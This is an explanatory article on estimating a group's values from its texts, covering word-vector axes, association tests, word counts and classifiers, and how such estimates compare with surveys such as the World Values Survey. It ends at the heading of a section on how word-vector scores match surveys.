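# Estimating the values of groups from their texts and checking the estimates against surveys

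## What does it mean to estimate a group's values from its texts?

People who share a language, a country or a religion write a lot of text, such as newspapers, novels, encyclopedias and forum posts. Over roughly the past decade, computational linguists and social psychologists have used statistical models of such text to estimate what a group values or believes, and have compared the estimates with surveys and the judgements of hired raters. An estimate is usually a number for a group and a topic, such as the share of Japanese speakers who would accept a given claim.

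In *Identifying Distributional Perspective Differences from Colingual Groups*, Tian, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2020) took a sentence from Reddit claiming that the free market provides essential services much worse than the government does, and with more fraud and corruption. They translated it and asked about twenty raters from each colingual group (people who share a language, whatever their country) whether they agreed. Among the Chinese raters, 72% agreed, compared with 17% of the Japanese raters. With about twenty raters per group, each percentage has a standard error of around ten points, and the raters were recruited online, so the exact figures should not be given much weight. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 55 points.

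Without raters, someone would have to estimate that gap from the Chinese and Japanese Wikipedias alone. Some passages suggest the same difference. A Chinese article describes how the state controls the vital sectors of the economy and protects a large part of it through state-owned assets. Japanese articles recount the view that government should interfere in the market as little as possible, and mention the country's ten private regional power companies. But none of these passages is about whether markets do a worse job than governments, and a person who already knew the raters' answers could easily find passages that fit them. It is harder to estimate the 72 and the 17 from millions of such sentences without knowing the answers.

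### Values, attitudes and norms

A value is a broad, lasting view of what is desirable, such as security or equality. Much of this research borrows the theory of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who lists six features of values. The most important here is that values "transcend specific actions and situations", which sets them apart from attitudes and norms (Schwartz, 2022, *Understanding values*). Values are also ordered by importance. Nearly everyone thinks well of both security and freedom, so it is the order that characterises a person.

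An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of one particular thing, such as divorce or the free market. The Reddit claim expresses an attitude. Inferring a value from an attitude is uncertain, because an attitude usually bears on several values. A rater may prefer government services because they want security or because they care about equality. The claim is also partly factual, so two people with identical values may disagree about it because one of them has had a good electricity company.

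A norm is an informal rule that governs behaviour in a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's influential account, in which people follow a norm because they expect others to follow it and believe others think it ought to be followed. On this account, a norm depends on what people believe about each other, so it can survive even when few members privately favour it.

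The reference article *Values* (2015) notes that psychologists readily speak of a society's values but seldom discuss attitudes as a group-level phenomenon. Computational researchers mostly ignore this custom. When they assign an attitude to "the Chinese", the number is normally a share or mean of individual answers, which need not reflect anything collective.

### Four things the number can describe

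The most obvious candidate for a group's values is what its members themselves endorse, which the raters' figures of 72% and 17% are meant to measure.

What members believe other members endorse can differ widely from what members themselves endorse. The Stanford Encyclopedia recounts a 1972 study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Social scientists call this pluralistic ignorance. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) cites a survey of 125 countries in which 69% of people were willing to give 1% of their income to fight climate change, while people on average put the figure for their compatriots at 43%. A researcher cannot correct for the gap by subtracting a constant, because its direction can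 vary between countries. In the human part of *Whose Norms?* (2026), participants in Britain left somewhat more room for personal preference in their own choices than in what they took to be socially appropriate, while participants in the United States and South Africa left less.

Members write selectively, covering what is disputed, new or worth showing off and leaving out what everyone around them takes for granted. They also imply things they would not assert. Durrheim, Schuld and colleagues (2022), in *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, give the example of a British Home Office policy that "unaccompanied asylum seeking children" should get the support they need. The quoted phrase can convey both care for the children and distrust of asylum seekers. These psychologists consider the text worth measuring for its own sake, because it is the language environment in which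 individuals form their judgements. On this view, a measure of the text does not have to match the average of what those individuals would tell an interviewer. That is a reasonable position, but anyone who takes it can no longer present the measure as an estimate of a survey result.

Finally, an estimate may reflect what other people write about the group. Durrheim and colleagues looked up the words most closely related to "foreigners" in South African newspaper articles and found violence, xenophobia, citizenship and legality, and nothing about travel or food. These associations show how the newspapers write about foreigners, so they can't be used to estimate what foreigners in South Africa value. This mistake is much harder to avoid with a model trained on the whole internet, where much of the text about Algeria, for example, comes from people who have never been there.

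The Wikipedia passages on the Chinese economy show that these can be hard to tell apart. Because Chinese speakers wrote them, the passages count as what members write. But they describe the official economic system, which the writers may or may not like, and a reader can get a fair idea from them of what people are expected to think.

### A spread as well as an average

A group has a spread of views as well as an average. Suppose that on a scale from 1 to 5 every member of one group answers 3, while in another group half the members answer 1 and the other half 5. Both groups average 3, so an estimate of the mean alone would treat them as identical. *WORLDVALUESBENCH* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares whole distributions of answers. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. With the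 scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the distance between these two groups is 0.5.

For a yes-or-no claim the problem is smaller, since a share of 50% already shows an even split. But the share doesn't show who stands on which side, and language models can be poor at predicting this even when they have some idea of the group as a whole. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) gave two small language models the demographic backstories of 685 real respondents per country from the European Social Survey, which surveys random samples in 30 countries. The models' answers to 42 questions captured almost none of the differences between individuals within a country, though the test was large enough to detect even a very weak relation.

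Outsiders may do something similar, because it is easier to see a culture as uniform from a distance. In *Whose Norms?*, participants agreed with each other least when the scenario was set in their own country.

### How words become numbers

A corpus is a large collection of text. In this field, a researcher usually takes it to represent a group, as with the Japanese Wikipedia or a century of one newspaper. Every method in the field relies on the distributional idea, which is that words used in similar contexts tend to have related meanings. A reader who doesn't know the word "oolong" but has seen it near "cup", "brew" and "leaves" can guess that it is a kind of tea.

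The simplest way to turn this into numbers is to count. Suppose that in a small corpus "tea" occurs 8 times near "drink", 6 times near "cup" and never near "court", which gives the list (8, 6, 0). Suppose the list for "coffee" is (9, 7, 0) and the list for "judge" is (1, 0, 12). Each list is a word vector, which one can picture as an arrow in space. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The cosine is nearly 1.00 for "tea" and "coffee" and 0.07 for "tea" and "judge".

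Modern word vectors, also called word embeddings, are made by training a program to predict missing words. Durrheim and colleagues illustrate this with a headline about American immigration officers arresting 128 illegal immigrants in California, with the word after "illegal" removed. The program assigns weights to candidates such as "immigrants", "refugees" and "foreigners", compares its prediction with the actual word, adjusts its numbers slightly, and repeats this over millions of sentences. After training, each word has a list of numbers, typically 200 to 500 of them. No single number means anything by itself, but words that could fill the same gaps have similar lists.

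Opposites often lie close together because they fill many of the same gaps, as "good" and "bad" do, or "he" and "she". Closeness between two words therefore shows that people use them in similar ways, but does not by itself show approval of anything.

A language model is a program trained to predict missing or next words, and a multilingual one is trained on many languages at once. The training resembles that of word vectors, but a language model computes a new representation of each word from the sentence around it, so "market" is represented differently in "free market" and "fish market". It can also assign a likelihood to a whole sentence or answer a question. Today's chatbots use large models of this kind. A distributional representation is any numerical description of a word or sentence learned from contexts, whether it is a fixed vector or the temporary internal state of a language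 model.

Nothing in this training concerns values, but researchers hope that people's views affect their word use. If writers of Japanese mention government intervention mostly alongside waste and failure, the numbers will reflect that. But the numbers also reflect which topics come up, facts about the country, and the style of the source. For example, an encyclopedia article on famine will put "government" near "failure" in any language.

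### The yardsticks

To find out whether an estimate is any good, researchers need something to hold it against, and a few instruments recur throughout the literature.

The World Values Survey is a repeated survey of values and attitudes in national samples around the world. According to Zhao and colleagues, its seventh wave ran from 2017 to 2022 and covered 94,728 people in 64 countries or territories, who all received the same 290 questions. A typical question is how important leisure time is in the respondent's life, on a scale from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important). Many of the questions are about attitudes rather than values, and some are about neither, such as those on age and income.

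The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede used questionnaires that IBM employees in dozens of countries had filled in around 1970 to score each country on dimensions such as individualism, power distance (how far people accept that power is unequal) and uncertainty avoidance. A later version has six dimensions. Hofstede's dimensions describe whole countries, so a country's individualism score can't be used to judge how individualist any one person in it is.

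Schwartz's theory starts with the individual and identifies ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. They form a circle in which neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict, so someone who puts great weight on tradition tends to put little on stimulation. The European Social Survey (2023) measures values of this sort, so researchers can compute averages for countries.

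Word-level studies often use rating scales between opposite words. The psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues introduced these scales in the 1950s as the semantic differential. A person marks where "nurse", for example, falls between "good" and "bad" or between "strong" and "weak". Such ratings suit word vectors because both attach a number to a single word. But the ratings record associations, and a person can know that a word sounds feminine without thinking that it should.

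### Agreement within a group and agreement between groups

Comparisons between text scores and survey scores nearly always end in a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two series rise and fall together. The usual version, Pearson's, takes each score's distance from its own series' average, multiplies the paired distances, adds up the products and divides by a term for the overall size of the distances:

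r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, applies the same formula to the ranks (highest, second highest and so on) instead of the scores. It is safer when the scale of a score is arbitrary, as it is for most text scores. For example, a text score of 0.85 does not mean that 85% of the group agrees.

What the correlation runs over matters more than which version one picks. Take two invented groups, A and B, and three claims.

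| | Survey, A | Text, A | Survey, B | Text, B | Survey, A minus B | Text, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.10 | −0.05 |
| Claim 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
| Claim 3 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.10 | −0.05 |

The within-group correlation measures how well text and survey agree across many items for one group. It is about 0.99 for group A and about 0.95 for group B, and the rank correlation is 1 in both. The between-group correlation measures how well text and survey agree on how the groups differ, and here it is −1. The last two columns show that wherever A scores above B in the survey, it scores below B in the text, so the text is wrong about the direction of the difference on every claim.

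Both results hold because the two groups rank the claims in largely the same order. Everyone likes claim 1 and hardly anyone likes claim 3, so scores from any text that reflects this order will correlate well with either group's survey scores. The text scores of B are identical to the survey scores of A, and swapping the two corpora would have given correlations of 1.00 and 0.99, higher than the correct pairing gave. A within-group correlation can therefore be high even if we have learned nothing about what distinguishes the group.

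Real data can look much like the invented example. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four recent large language models to estimate how appropriate people in each of 90 societies find 150 everyday scenarios, such as arguing at a party. They compared the estimates with ratings from more than 25,000 participants. Across the scenarios within a society, the average correlation was between 0.83 and 0.87, depending on the model. Across societies for a given scenario, it was between 0.23 and 0.33. (This second figure compares many societies on one scenario at a time, while the invented example compared two groups on several claims. Both comparisons remove the order that the groups share.) The participants were convenience samples, on average 70% students, so some of the mismatch may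 come from the survey. Noise in the ratings explains little of the mismatch, since the researchers calculated that a perfect predictor would still have reached about 0.90.

The failure varied by behaviour. For GPT-5, the correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.07 for talking. Eriksson and colleagues tentatively suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences over vulgar behaviour. If so, no model of text can pick up a difference that nobody writes about.

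Even with a between-group correlation of 1, the text estimates could still differ from the survey results, because correlation ignores level and spread. In the table, the text differences are half the size of the survey differences, and doubling them would not change the correlation. The same 90-society comparison found errors in both spread and level. The estimated differences between societies were less than half the measured size, and all four models rated behaviour as less acceptable on average than the participants did.

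### Why anyone wants such estimates

Given these difficulties, asking people directly is usually better where it is possible. But surveys are expensive. National teams in the World Values Survey have to raise their own money, and teams in Germany, Mexico, Chile and several other countries were still looking for funds a year into the eighth wave, when the World Values Survey (2025) called for new investigators. It also lacked people to lead the work in many countries in Central America, sub-Saharan Africa, South-East Asia and the Middle East. Minorities within a country, and language communities that cross borders, are often too small a part of any national sample to analyse separately.

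Surveys also miss most of the past. The World Values Survey goes back a little over forty years, and nobody can now interview people who read newspapers in 1855. Texts from earlier periods survive, though, and they are often the only realistic basis for estimating how values changed. Durrheim and colleagues describe studies that track the meaning of "equality" in the New York Times from 1855 to 2016, or the association of women with family and men with science in English books from 1800 onwards.

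Besides the scholarly reasons for estimating a group's values, there is a more recent practical one. AI assistants talk to people around the world, and their developers want them to anticipate what a user in Hanoi or Lagos will find rude.

Language models can estimate a population's beliefs cheaply. Powdthavee and Geiger asked models to estimate, from a country's name alone, what share of the population its residents believe is willing to pay for climate action. The best model was off by 7.6 percentage points on average, and by 5.4 points when the prompt also included the share who were actually willing, a figure that itself comes from a survey. Errors were larger in poorer countries and in those where fewer people are online. Surveys are also scarce in many of these countries, so the estimates tend to be least accurate where there is the least survey data to use instead.

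## How is a body of text turned into a value score?

Researchers turn a corpus into a value score in two main ways. Some train word vectors on a group's texts and measure whether a word such as "divorce" lies nearer to "good" or to "bad". Others count how often individual words or sentences in the texts express a value. The two methods are prone to different errors, but with both, comparing groups is harder than scoring a single group.

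### From a corpus to a value axis

The word-vector method starts with a corpus. It has to be large, because the vector of a rare word depends on the few sentences in which the word happens to appear. Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2018), in *The Geometry of Culture*, used ready-made vectors from 100 billion words of American news and trained others on Google's scanned books, which amount to about 6% of all books ever published. Researchers clean the text before training, and small choices can have side effects. Kozlowski and colleagues converted the books to lower case to raise the counts of rare words, which left four usable pairs of words for race instead of six.

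The next step is training. The widely used program word2vec moves a window through the text, covering, for example, four words on either side of a central word. In one version, every word w has a vector, and every word c that may appear near it has a vector from a second set. The program treats the chance of finding c near w as proportional to exp(w · c), where the dot product w · c is found by multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding the results. Training raises the dot product for words that occur together and lowers it for words drawn at random.

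The researcher then chooses pairs of opposite words, such as "good" and "bad" or "right" and "wrong". Subtracting the vector for "bad" from the vector for "good" gives an arrow that points from bad to good. The average of several such arrows is the value axis. With n pairs, and with pᵢ and qᵢ as the positive and negative word of each pair, the axis is

v = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)

The score of any other word is the cosine of the angle between its vector and the axis, where |w| stands for the length of a vector:

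score(w) = (w · v) / (|w| |v|)

Suppose a corpus yields vectors of only two numbers each: (5, 3) for "good", (3, 5) for "bad", (4, 2) for "right" and (3, 4) for "wrong". The differences within the two pairs are (2, −2) and (1, −2). Their average, (1.5, −2), is the axis, and its length is 2.5. Suppose also that the vector for "market" is (12, 5) and the vector for "tax" is (5, 12), both with a length of 13. The dot product of "market" with the axis is 12 × 1.5 − 5 × 2 = 8, and dividing by 13 × 2.5 gives a score of about 0.25. For "tax", the dot product is −16.5 and the score is about −0.51.

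| Word | Vector | Cosine with "good" | Cosine with "bad" | Score on the axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| market | (12, 5) | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| tax | (5, 12) | 0.80 | 0.99 | −0.51 |

The cosine between "tax" and "good" is as high as 0.80 only because "good" and "bad" are close together, with a cosine of 0.88, so it doesn't show approval on its own. The subtraction removes what "good" and "bad" have in common, leaving only their difference.

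A single pair makes a poor axis, since each word has other meanings ("right" is also a direction and a political camp). Kozlowski and colleagues averaged six to ten pairs for each axis because this agreed better with people's ratings than any one pair did. They also considered giving more weight to the pairs that best predict the ratings. This would automatically raise the agreement, but it requires ratings, which nobody can collect from readers in 1900. Ratings used to set the weights also can't serve as an independent check on the result.

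With "good" and "bad" as poles, the method measures something like an attitude. Durrheim and colleagues describe a study that used 600 billion words of online text to place twenty social categories, including Muslims, Christians and the unemployed, on such an axis. Scoring the word for a value, such as "security", on the same axis would not directly show where that value ranks among a group's values, because nearly every group will speak well of security.

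Researchers retrain the vectors on different parts of the corpus to see how much a score depends on the particular texts. Kozlowski and colleagues used twenty parts and, according to Durrheim and colleagues, got a 90% confidence interval of 0.213 to 0.224 for the cosine between a rugged–delicate axis and the gender axis. The interval is narrow, so the score is stable, but a stable score can still be misleading. Durrheim and colleagues wonder whether "first lady" would get a masculine score because it often occurs near "president", an error that more text of the same kind would not remove.

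### The word embedding association test

A related method compares two sets of words. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, modelled it on a psychological test in which people sort words under time pressure. People sort faster when "flower" and "pleasant" share a response key than when "insect" and "pleasant" do.

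The text version needs two sets of target words, X (flowers) and Y (insects), and two sets of attribute words, A (pleasant) and B (unpleasant). Each target word gets an association score:

s(w) = average of cos(w, a) over all a in A − average of cos(w, b) over all b in B

The effect size is the gap between the two sets of target words, divided by the standard deviation of all their scores:

d = [average of s over X − average of s over Y] / SD of s over X and Y together

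In an invented example, "rose" scores 0.30, "tulip" 0.20, "wasp" −0.10 and "moth" −0.20. The flowers average 0.25 and the insects −0.15, a gap of 0.40. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of all four scores, 0.206, gives a d of 1.94, where the highest possible value is 2. To test for chance, one splits the same four words into two pairs in every possible way and counts how often the gap is at least as large as the real one. Only the true split, one of six, reaches 0.40, so p is 1/6. With 25 flowers and 25 insects there are about 126 trillion splits, so p can be very small.

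Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found an effect size of 1.50 for flowers and insects, using word vectors trained on 840 billion words from the web. The psychologists who devised the original test had found 1.35 with 32 participants. The two numbers are not directly comparable because, as Caliskan-Islam and colleagues point out, the "subjects" in the text version are words. The standard deviation in that version measures how much the flower and insect words vary among themselves, not how far the writers agree with one another.

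The test also compares the two groups of words only with each other. If "wasp" scored 0.15 and "moth" 0.05 in the example, the effect size would still be 1.66, even though all four words would be on the pleasant side. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) criticises such studies for using short word lists and often no neutral words for comparison. A few dozen neutral words would show whether insects score low or flowers score unusually high.

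The association score s(w) is nearly the same as the axis score. If every word vector has a length of 1, a cosine is a dot product, and the average of w · a minus the average of w · b equals w · v, where v runs from the centre of B to the centre of A. So s(w) is the axis score multiplied by the length of v. The two scores rank words identically within one corpus, but they can differ between corpora, because association scores are larger in magnitude when "good" and "bad" lie further apart. The axis score and the effect size both divide out the length of v.

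Neither measure separates value judgments from facts. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues scored the names of 50 occupations for their association with female and male words, and the scores correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women in each occupation in American labour statistics. A feminine score for "nurse" may therefore reflect only the fact that most nurses are women.

### Two groups, two sets of coordinates

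To compare groups, a researcher usually trains separate word vectors on each group's texts. The resulting sets of vectors don't share a coordinate system, because training determines the angles between words but not the orientation of the whole set.

In the two-dimensional example, suppose that a second group wrote the same texts, but training happened to rotate all its vectors by 90 degrees. "Market" would move from (12, 5) to (−5, 12). The cosine between the two vectors for "market" would be 0, which would wrongly suggest that the word's meaning differs completely between the groups. But the second group's axis would also rotate, from (1.5, −2) to (2, 1.5), so "market" would still score 0.25 on it.

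Scoring each group on its own axis therefore avoids the problem. Kozlowski and colleagues did this for American and British books published between 1890 and 1910, scoring words on an axis from poor to rich. "Nobility" and "rank" scored as more upper-class in the British books, while "cotton" was associated with wealth only in the American ones. The comparison assumes that the axis words mean the same in both corpora and that nothing else about the corpora affects the scores. *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) gives reason to doubt the second assumption, because it found that the results of association tests depended on the training method and that biases were weaker in vectors trained on social media. If one group is represented by its newspapers and another by its tweets, part of the difference between their scores will come from the type of text.

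The alternative is to rotate one space onto the other. Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016), in *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, did this for successive decades of English, French, German and Chinese books. Put the vectors of all shared words into two tables, W₁ and W₂, with one column per word in the same order. The best rotation R is the one that brings the columns as close together as possible:

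R = the Q that minimises ‖Q W₁ − W₂‖, subject to QᵀQ = I

The double bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The condition QᵀQ = I allows only rotations and reflections, which leave the angles within a space unchanged. The singular value decomposition W₂W₁ᵀ = UΣVᵀ gives the solution directly as R = UVᵀ.

Rotation preserves angles, so it doesn't change a score on the group's own axis. It matters when a researcher wants to compare "market" directly across the two corpora or score both groups on a single axis. Using a single axis means judging one group's words by what "good" and "bad" mean in the other group's texts.

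Rotation assumes that the groups use most words in the same way, so that the bulk of the vocabulary can hold the two spaces in place. If they differ across a large part of the vocabulary, the best fit hides some of the real difference and creates false differences in words that both groups use alike. For two languages, someone also has to supply a list of translations to say which columns belong together. (Simple counts, like those for "tea" and "coffee" earlier, need no rotation because each column already stands for a known neighbouring word. Hamilton and colleagues found such count-based vectors less reliable for discovering changes.)

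Their results also show that a difference between corpora can easily be mistaken for a difference in meaning. They listed the ten words whose word2vec vectors had moved most in English fiction between the 1900s and the 1990s, and judged that seven, including "gay", had genuinely changed in meaning. "Romance" was on the list only because some scanned covers carried advertisements. In the larger collection of all books, scientific terms filled the list because the mix of books had changed. Two groups' corpora can easily differ that much.

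### When the words do not match

Most comparisons of cultures involve translated axis words, and a bad translation can reverse a result. In the example, "good", "bad", "market" and "tax" might have exactly the same positions in a second group's texts as in the first group's, but the translator's words for "right" and "wrong" might have other uses in that language. The French "droit", for instance, correctly translates "right" in the sense of a legal entitlement, but also means "law" and "straight". If these other uses make the difference between the translated words (2, 2) instead of (1, −2), the axis becomes (2, 0), and the score of "tax" rises from −0.51 to 0.38. The two groups then seem to disagree about tax, although the word is used identically in their texts.

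Averaging many pairs dilutes one bad translation, but it doesn't help if the whole idea differs between languages. *Global Voices, Local Biases* (2023) extends the association test to 24 languages. Its annotators received the English words with machine translations and could supply several translations where one was not enough, as well as masculine and feminine forms. They also added local words, such as chamomile and rose hip for the Danish list of flowers. The project dropped a test based on the names of young and old people, because such names may not carry over to other languages. Words for authority or decency are likely to be harder to translate than words for flowers and insects, which are among the easiest.

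The word being scored can cause the same trouble, even within one language. In the comparison of American and British books, "tenement" was strongly associated with the lower class in the United States but neutral in Britain. Kozlowski and colleagues explain that the British did not use the word for low-income urban housing, so the gap reflects a difference in what the word refers to and is not evidence of how the two countries regarded the poor. They also chose not to trace race through the twentieth century, partly because the words for racial groups kept changing and the axis would have had to change with them.

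### Counting words and statements

The other group of methods counts words instead of using geometry. In the simplest version, a researcher lists words for each value and computes the share of a text's words that are on the list. If 10 words in a 500-word blog post are on the "family" list, the post's family score is 2%.

Shen, Wilson and Mihalcea, in *Measuring Personal Values in Cross-Cultural User-Generated Content*, used word lists for 50 categories, including family, religion, justice and hard work. They note that such word lists are never complete, and that a search for every word beginning with "happi" also catches "happing". "Father" may belong to family or to religion. This ambiguity mattered little for their lists, since only 115 of 1,419 matches in a hand-labelled collection were unrelated to the intended meaning.

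Gaps in the lists were a bigger problem. To fix this, Shen and colleagues averaged the word vectors in a list, averaged the word vectors in a document, and took the cosine between the two averages. A document about mothers and cousins then scores high on family even if none of its words is on the list. They showed hired judges one post with a high score for a category and one with a middling score, and asked which expressed the category better. The judges agreed with the vector version 81% of the time and with plain counting 67%.

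They then scored English-language blogs from 13 countries, keeping only posts that contained the word "I". They averaged the scores by author before averaging by country, so that prolific bloggers would not dominate their country's score. They could compare the scores for nine countries with the World Values Survey. Countries whose bloggers wrote more about religion had more members of religious organisations. But where bloggers wrote more about security, people felt less secure in their neighbourhoods, and where bloggers wrote more about trust, people trusted others less.

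Shen and colleagues suggest that people write about values they feel are under threat. This remains a guess, because the study covered nine countries and the explanation came after the result. But the reversal shows a basic weakness of word lists. They measure how much a group writes about something, so a blogger who complains about burglaries and one who praises the police both raise the security score.

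### Survey items as hypotheses

Textual inference is meant to capture a passage's stance as well as its topic. A language model classifies the passage as supporting a hypothesis, contradicting it or doing neither. In *Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism*, Benkler, Mosaphir and colleagues (2023) took their hypotheses from five World Values Survey items that separate traditional from secular societies, including "God is very important in my life" and "Abortion is never justifiable". A passage scores 1 if it resonates with the hypothesis, −1 if it conflicts with it and 0 if it is neutral.

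The five labels are combined with weights from earlier statistical analyses of the survey, which show how strongly each item is tied to the traditional–secular dimension. The weight is 0.70 for God, 0.61 for abortion and 0.51 for respect for authority. Each item also has an opposite wording, such as "God is irrelevant to my life". If hₖ is the label for the traditional wording of item k, gₖ the label for the secular wording and λₖ the weight, the score (with higher meaning more traditional) is

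score = ½ Σ λₖ (hₖ − gₖ)

The opposite wording is included because survey items are extreme. A passage saying "God is moderately important to me" conflicts with both the traditional and the secular statement about God. It would score −0.70 (secular) with the traditional wording alone and 0.70 (traditional) with the secular wording alone. Using both gives 0, which fits a moderate view. When Benkler and colleagues scored their texts with one set of wordings at a time, the results shifted in these directions and varied much more.

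Those texts were 56,400 answers from a language model playing people of various nationalities and ages, often to direct questions about God or abortion, rather than a group's own writing. The researchers had earlier applied the method to folktales. In an ordinary corpus, most sentences are neutral towards all five items, so an average over the corpus will mostly reflect how often these topics come up. A researcher can leave out the neutral sentences, but the rest will include quotations, reported speech and the opinions of fictional characters, which may not be the writer's own views.

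### How misclassification distorts a count

The third way to count is to train a classifier. Experts mark the values expressed in thousands of sentences, and a program learns from these examples to label new ones. Researchers then compare groups by the share of their sentences labeled with a given value.

Every classifier makes mistakes, and their effect on the count is simple to work out. Let p be the true share of sentences that express the value. The true positive rate (TPR) is the proportion of these that the classifier labels correctly. The false positive rate (FPR) is the proportion of the other sentences that it labels by mistake. The reported share is then

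reported share = TPR · p + FPR · (1 − p) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · p

Suppose the TPR is 0.6 and the FPR is 0.05. A group with a true share of 10% gets a measured share of 10.5% (6% from correct labels and 4.5% from mistakes), and a group with a true share of 20% gets 16% (12% and 4%). These measured shares are off by only 0.5 and 4 points, but the difference between the groups shrinks from 10 points to 5.5. The last form of the equation shows that the difference between any two true shares is multiplied by TPR − FPR, which is 0.55 here.

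The count is less accurate for rarer values. When 2% of sentences express a value, the classifier labels 6.1% as expressing it, and four out of five of those labels are wrong. The count is correct only when the true share is about 11%, because the missed sentences and false labels then cancel out.

So far the two groups had the same error rates. Suppose instead that the FPR is 0.05 in one group and 0.10 in the other, while both have a true share of 10% and a TPR of 0.6. The reported shares are then 10.5% and 15%, a difference of 4.5 points even though the true shares are equal. This could easily happen if, for example, one group's newspapers use solemn language for routine matters.

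One can solve the equation for p and correct the count:

p = (reported share − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

With the right error rates for each group, this correction recovers the true shares. But a researcher who measured a single FPR of 0.075 over both groups would get 5.7% and 14.3%. The correction would then nearly double the false difference, from 4.5 to 8.6 points.

### A test on party manifestos and news

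Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, examined how much this matters in practice, using 2,648 news articles and party manifestos with about 74,000 sentences. The documents were originally in nine languages, and the classifier processed them in English, mostly in machine translation. Experts had labelled each sentence with the values it appeals to, from a refined list of 19 Schwartz values. For instance, a sentence about underwater noise harming marine animals appeals to concern for nature. Yeste and Rosso compared the classifier's counts with the experts' labels on 14,569 sentences they had set aside.

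The classifier gives each sentence a probability for each value, and a threshold turns the probability into a yes or a no. Yeste and Rosso compared four rules for setting the threshold. The first uses the default of 0.5. The second uses the single threshold for all values that gives the best F1, a common measure of accuracy that balances missed labels against false ones. The third also uses the best F1 but sets a separate threshold for each value. The fourth, prevalence matching, sets each value's threshold so that the classifier assigns the label as often as the experts did in a separate annotated sample.

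They also tried correcting the counts. Calibrated averages adjust the probabilities so that a probability of 0.3 is correct about 30% of the time, then average them without applying a threshold. Adjusted counts use the equation for p above. The slope correction measures how much differences between groups shrink in the annotated sample and divides by that factor. In the table, a slope of 1 means that these differences keep their size on average, and a slope of 0.5 means that they are halved.

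| Method | Error in total count | Slope, manifestos vs news | Slope, between languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.5 | −39% | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Best F1, one threshold | +28% | 1.17 | 0.69 |
| Best F1, one per value | +30% | 1.14 | 0.70 |
| Prevalence matching | +1% | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Calibrated averages | 0% | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Adjusted counts (prevalence-matched) | +4% | 2.56 | 1.60 |
| Slope correction | +1% | 1.05 | 0.90 |

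The F1 thresholds and prevalence matching are equally accurate by the usual benchmark score, but their total counts differ by more than a quarter. F1 ignores the sentences that the classifier correctly leaves unlabelled, so a classifier scores better on a rare value if it applies the label liberally. Researchers commonly pick a classifier by its benchmark score, but that score doesn't show whether the counts are right.

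A correct total doesn't guarantee correct comparisons. Calibrated averages get the total right but shrink the differences between languages to 37% of their size. Prevalence matching seems to preserve the differences between manifestos and news, but Yeste and Rosso found that this is because two errors cancel out. For concern about the welfare of others, the classifier wrongly labelled 8.1% of the manifesto sentences that lack the value and 2.8% of such news sentences. The value was also more common in manifestos, so the false labels widened the gap that other errors had narrowed. These errors may not cancel out in another corpus. Adjusted counts assume equal error rates, so they inflate the differences when the rates are unequal, as in the example with 5.7% and 14.3%.

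The slope correction restored the average size of the differences between languages, but it also enlarged the noise. The average error over all 684 comparisons (36 pairs of languages times 19 values) rose from 1.29 to 1.54 percentage points.

The best remedy was to annotate some documents from every group, measure how far off the classifier's estimate was on them, and correct the estimate for the rest of that group by the same amount. If the classifier's estimate is 14% where the experts found 10%, the correction subtracts 4 points. Applied to calibrated averages, this reduced the average error to 0.94 points. It detected 86% of the 126 language differences that were clear in the experts' labels, compared with 49% for prevalence-matched counts. That result used about 58 annotated documents per language. With about 22, the method still did better than simple counts on the clear differences,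 but with about 6 it did worse.

Labels from a large language model gave inaccurate counts. Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, found between 61% and 86% too many values when Yeste and Rosso gave it examples, and 54% too few after they trained it on the experts' labels. With examples, it also reversed one of the clearest differences: manifestos appeal to stimulation (novelty and challenge) 4.8 points more often than news does, but the model's labels put news 3.2 points ahead. The study did not test today's best models, which are far more capable and might do much better, but their counts would need the same check.

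The experts' labels are a weak point in the comparison of languages. A different team annotated each language, and the teams found a value in 30% of the French and English sentences but in 86% of the Hebrew ones. Israeli journalists and politicians may well appeal to values more often, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Correcting each group's estimate with its own annotated documents builds each team's annotation habits into the estimates. The comparison of manifestos with news is safer, because the result is almost the same when each team's manifestos are compared only with news that the same team annotated.

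## How closely do word-vector scores match surveys?

Within a single society, word-vector scores match people's ratings closely on some topics, such as which jobs seem masculine, but barely on others. Differences between societies are harder to recover, and one apparent success depended largely on how often certain names occur in the text. Most of this research dates from 2018 to 2022, before many researchers turned to large language models.

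### Ratings of everyday things

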